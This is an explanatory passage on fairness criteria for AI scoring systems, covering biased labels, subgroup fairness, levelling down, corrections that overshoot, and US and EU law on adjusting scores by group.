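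Another option is to choose the fairness criterion by the harm that errors cause. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives everyone rated high risk a longer sentence. Suppose a high-risk rating adds 12 months, and the tool wrongly gives that rating to 40% of one group's non-reoffenders and 20% of the other's. The first group's non-reoffenders then serve 2.4 months more on average than the second's, so unequal error rates lead to unequal punishment. But some courts use risk scores to decide who gets extra support, where a wrong high-risk rating may help the person.

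The same reasoning applies to judges. If a language test decides whether someone may live in a country, the worst error is failing someone who speaks the language well enough, which is a reason to equalise sensitivity across groups. If a hospital relies on a certificate to decide who may operate, a pass should be equally reliable in every group. This doesn't settle every case, because a single verdict can do both kinds of harm. A less reliable pass also hurts the good candidates in group B, because employers may learn to discount their certificates.

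### Labels that mark one group down

All of this assumes that the labels are right. Suppose half the essays in each group are good, but human raters label a fifth of group B's good essays as bad. Then 50% of group A's essays and 40% of group B's are labelled good. A judge that matches these labels perfectly has a sensitivity and specificity of 1 in both groups, so it satisfies equalised odds. It is also calibrated, because the two criteria are compatible when prediction is perfect. Yet it marks a fifth of group B's good essays as bad, and none of group A's.

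A demographic parity constraint would make the judge pass ten more of every 100 essays from group B. Whether this helps depends on why the labels differ and on which extra essays the judge passes. The table shows the errors per 100 essays from group B.

| Judge | If the labels are right | If raters marked down good work |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the labels | 0 | 10 |
| Parity, passing the ten best of the failed essays | 10 | 0 |
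| Parity, passing ten failed essays at random | 10 | 17 |

In the right-hand column, only 10 of the 60 essays labelled bad are actually good. Random selection therefore finds fewer than two of them and passes about eight bad essays. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about health care, where rebalancing the labels leads to a less fair result if it changes the wrong patients' labels.

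One example is an American algorithm that used health costs as a measure of health needs. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Equalised odds would not have fixed this, because it would have used the same faulty measure of need.

The labels are the same in both columns of the table, so an evaluator can't tell from the data alone which column is real, but can rule out some explanations. If raters mark down a fifth of group B's good essays at random and make no other mistakes, no recognisable type of essay from that group can have good labels more than 80% of the time. If one type has them 95% of the time, that account of the bias is wrong. To learn more, the evaluator needs evidence from outside the labels, such as a matched-pair audit of the human raters, in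 which they mark the same essays with the names swapped.

How much of the raters' bias a judge learns depends partly on what it can infer about the writer. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) derives this for scorers of applications, in a model where the labels give every man b marks too many and every woman b too few. Label bias then adds

2b × (P(man), man's version − P(man), woman's version)

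to the gap between two versions of an application. P(man) is the probability that the applicant is a man, given how the scorer represents the application. If b is 2 and the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.3, the scorer adds 2 marks to the gap. If the representation reveals nothing about gender, it adds none. The paper's remedy is to describe each application by its scores on an interpretable rubric, which should carry less information about the applicant's group than a general-purpose embedding.

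### When a constraint can recover the truth

Fairness constraints usually lower accuracy measured against the labels, but if the labels are biased, a constraint can raise accuracy measured against the truth. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) works out when this happens. In its model, the best possible judge makes errors at the same rate η in both groups and passes the same share of each. Raters then randomly mislabel a share ν of group B's good essays as bad. Some of group B's essays may also be missing from the data.

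Suppose η is 20% and ν is 40%. Of the group B essays that the best judge would pass, 80% are good, but only 48% are still labeled good. A judge trained only to match the labels will therefore fail all of them.

Equal opportunity prevents this. A judge that fails everyone in group B has a sensitivity of zero there, so to meet the constraint it would have to fail everyone in group A too, which would produce many errors because group A's labels are right. The best judge meets the constraint even on the biased labels. Because the mislabelling is random, the good essays that keep their correct labels are a representative sample of all the good essays, and the judge's measured sensitivity stays the same.

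If no essays are missing, Blum and Stangl's condition for recovering the best judge reduces to

2rν(1 − η) < 1 − 2η

where r is group B's share of the data. With r at 25%, the left side is 0.16 and the right side is 0.60, so training under the constraint finds the best judge. If the condition fails, training produces a judge that fails everybody.

Equalised odds doesn't work here because some of group B's "bad" essays are mislabelled good ones. The best judge passes them, so its measured specificity is lower in group B and it violates the constraint. Blum and Stangl also reject demographic parity, but in their counterexample good essays are missing from the data. When only the labels are wrong, the best judge still passes equal shares of both groups. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, derived exact conditions for parity, which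 in this case reduce to the same inequality.

A simpler repair is to give group B's good labels more weight until the groups have equal rates of good labels, but this can fail when essays are missing from the data. Suppose 25 of every 100 essays in each group are good. Raters mislabel half of group B's good essays, and two thirds of its bad essays are missing. Group B then has 50 essays left, of which 12.5 on average have good labels. That is 25%, the same as group A's rate, so reweighting changes nothing, and a check of the overall rates would find no bias.

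It is a strong assumption that raters mislabel at random. If they always mark down good essays written in a dialect, a judge can learn to fail exactly those essays. Its sensitivity, measured against the labels, is then perfect in both groups, so it already satisfies equal opportunity and enforcing that criterion does not remove the bias. Such systematic mislabeling may be more common than random error, because raters presumably react to something in the text.

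Blum and Stangl also assume unlimited data. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, tested the theory on simulated data in which good examples from the smaller group were missing. They trained a simple seven-parameter model under equalised odds, which should work for this kind of bias. Its predictions matched those of the best possible model in 83.7% of cases with 300 training examples, 94.2% with 3,000 and 98.2% with 30,000. At 3,000 examples, an unconstrained model did better when 20% or less of the smaller group's good examples were missing. Equalised odds also failed to recover the best possible model when the groups' base rates differed. The simulated labels were very noisy, so cleaner data might need fewer examples.

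Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, used records of 856 school students that contained both human predictions of how each student would do and the actual results. They trained models on the human predictions under various fairness methods. Fairer models agreed less with the human predictions but were more accurate about the actual results. Methods that looked best on the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy did worse against the actual results, so an evaluator with only biased labels could easily pick the wrong method. This is one small data set, and the school results may also be biased.

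Another approach is to write the suspected bias into the model. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) did this for labels of facial features in photographs, where annotators' mistakes about whether a mouth was open correlated with other features, such as smiling. Training on cleaned labels improved the results by about 10%, and modelling the bias recovered part of that gain without cleaned labels. Including several features at once helped. The method depends on someone guessing correctly how the errors arose.

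### Subgroups that single attributes hide

Even with correct labels, a judge can look fair on each attribute separately and still be unfair to people with a particular combination of attributes. Suppose four equally large groups write equally good essays, and the judge passes their essays at these rates.

| | Native speakers | Second-language writers | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 70% | 30% | 50% |
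| Women | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Together | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Separate audits by gender and by language can each show no gap even when a model's evaluations are biased against a group defined by both, such as women who write in a particular language. Kearns and colleagues named this problem "fairness gerrymandering" in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

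Checking every subgroup soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 subgroups, since a subgroup's definition can require, exclude or ignore each attribute. Kearns's team proved that finding an unfairly treated subgroup is as hard as a standard learning problem, finding a rule that predicts labels slightly better than chance. The two problems are related because a subgroup with an unusual pass rate is itself a rule that helps predict the judge's verdicts. No known method solves this problem efficiently in the worst case, but ordinary machine learning often does well in practice.

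Their training method is a game between two programs. An auditor looks for the subgroup that the current judge treats worst, and a learner adjusts the judge to reduce that disparity while keeping its scores as accurate as possible. A search through thousands of subgroups will also find disparities due to chance, so an evaluator should confirm any finding on essays that were not used in the search.

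*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes the problem as common in practice and cites a 2019 study in which standard methods often produced models that met the constraint for each attribute but broke it for combinations of attributes. Defrance's team measured the effect on census data, using a model with no fairness correction. The largest relative difference between any group's rate and the overall rate was 17% for sex, age and race taken separately, and 48% for their combinations. Some increase is inevitable, because splitting groups can never reduce the largest difference, and small groups vary more by chance.

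### Missing and guessed group labels

Most of these methods require data on group membership, which evaluators often lack. Some evaluators guess it from names or from the text itself. Choi and colleagues list guessing as one of three options for a reward model, along with using recorded attributes and using none.

If the guesses about people's groups are wrong at random, they hide part of the gap in pass rates. Suppose the judge passes 60% of group A and 40% of group B, the groups are equally large, and 80% of the guesses in each group are right. The pass rate is then 56% for people guessed to be in A and 44% for those guessed to be in B, so the gap appears to be 12 points instead of 20.

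Guessing people's group from their writing can exaggerate a gap instead. Suppose native speakers pass 60% of the time. Half of the second-language writers are fluent and also pass 60% of the time, and the rest pass 20%, so the true gap is again 20 points. If a classifier labels every fluent writer a native speaker, the measured pass rates are 60% and 20%, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who asks even a modest random sample of people which group they belong to can estimate the classifier's errors and correct for them.

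### Closing a gap by making results worse

A judge can meet a fairness constraint without helping anyone. Suppose its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9 in group A and 0.8 in group B. Replacing a quarter of group A's verdicts with coin flips would lower both of that group's rates to 0.8 and so achieve equalised odds. With 1,000 essays from each group, errors in group A would rise from 100 to 200, while errors in group B would stay at 200.

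Philosophers call this levelling down. An optimiser may do something similar if worsening one group's results is the easiest way to meet the constraint. Random changes of this kind are useful mainly as a baseline that a real method should beat. Defrance's team mentions a benchmark called Fairea, which flips a model's verdicts at random to mark the worst acceptable trade-off. To detect levelling down, an evaluator should report each group's error rates before and after the correction, since the gap between groups can't reveal it alone.

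The objection is weaker when places are limited. If a university admits exactly 100 students, every place that goes to a weaker candidate from group A is one that a stronger candidate from group B can't have, so making the judge stricter towards A helps B. This doesn't apply to essay marks, because lowering one student's mark doesn't raise anyone else's.

### Corrections that overshoot

A correction can also create a bias in the opposite direction, often because the evaluator estimated the original bias from too little data. Suppose a judge marks group B one point too low relative to group A, and the evaluator has 25 human-marked essays from each group. If the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, the estimated gap has a standard error of 2.8 points. If the evaluator subtracts the full estimate, the remaining gap has a 72% chance of being larger than the original. With 400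 essays per group, the chance falls to 16%. Applying only part of an uncertain correction reduces this risk.

A correction can also introduce bias if it stays in place after the judge changes. If an employer adds three points for a group that the judge marks three points too low, and the next version of the judge marks that group one point too high, the group ends up four points too high. Bias can also depend on the format. The models in Lukk's benchmark favoured minority claimants when rating appeals singly but penalised some groups when ranking them, so a correction fitted to the ratings could have made the rankings worse for those groups.

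People may also disagree about whether a correction has gone too far. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) gave six models pairs of candidates with identical qualifications but different demographics. When the models had to choose, all six favoured whichever candidate came first. Averaged over both orders, their choices leaned towards the candidate from the marginalised group. The researchers treat equal outcomes as the target, in line with American law on disparate treatment, but acknowledge that this target is contested. Supporters of affirmative action who think a tie should go to the disadvantaged candidate would not call this lean an overcorrection.

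### Whether to adjust scores by group

The most direct correction is to give each group its own adjustment or pass mark. Suppose two students both deserve 60, but the judge marks group B four points too low, so the student in group B gets 56 and the other gets 60. With a pass mark of 58, a procedure that ignores group membership fails the group B student, while one that adds four points to group B's marks passes both. Supporters argue that only the second procedure treats equal work equally.

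Cruz and Hardt (2024), cited by Defrance and colleagues, found that group-specific pass marks applied to the most accurate unconstrained models meet a fairness constraint with no more loss of accuracy than methods that change the data or the training.

Opponents object that a group's average error is a poor guide to an individual's. If the judge's four-point error for group B comes from an eight-point penalty on the half who write in a dialect, adding four points to everyone in the group gives the other half four points they didn't earn and leaves the dialect writers four points short. A student from group A who writes in the same dialect gets no correction. The adjustment also requires the university to record a sensitive attribute for every student and use it in every decision. If the labels used to estimate the four-point error are wrong, the adjustment itself introduces discrimination.

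On employment, American law strongly favours the opponents. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from adjusting scores or using different cutoffs on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that a city could not discard the results of a promotion exam because of their racial pattern without strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for the exam's unequal effects. In 2023 the Court also rejected race-conscious university admissions.

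Federal law still prohibits employers from using tests that disproportionately exclude one group unless the tests are related to the job, although a 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give such cases low priority. It is less clear how the ban on adjusting scores applies to a judge that developers trained under a fairness constraint but that is never given a candidate's group. Such a judge is easier to defend than separate pass marks because it applies one rule to everybody, but the developers used group membership to choose that rule.

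EU law is somewhat more permissive. It allows "positive action" for disadvantaged groups, within limits that the Court of Justice set in cases about women in public employment. An employer may prefer a woman over an equally qualified man if it still considers each candidate individually (*Marschall*, 1997), but may not prefer a candidate who is clearly less qualified (*Abrahamsson*, 2000). A separate pass mark could break the second rule, unless the employer can show that the mark corrects an error in measuring qualifications.

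The EU's AI Act of 2024 also addresses the shortage of group data. Providers of high-risk systems, which include tools for hiring and marking exams, may process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. This permission does not by itself authorise different pass marks for different groups.

In both jurisdictions, it is safer to correct the cause of an error than to compensate a group for it. If the judge marks down a dialect, a developer can retrain the judge on pairs of essays that differ only in dialect. This would help everyone who writes that way, including students from group A. The university would not need to know anyone's group when it marks their work.
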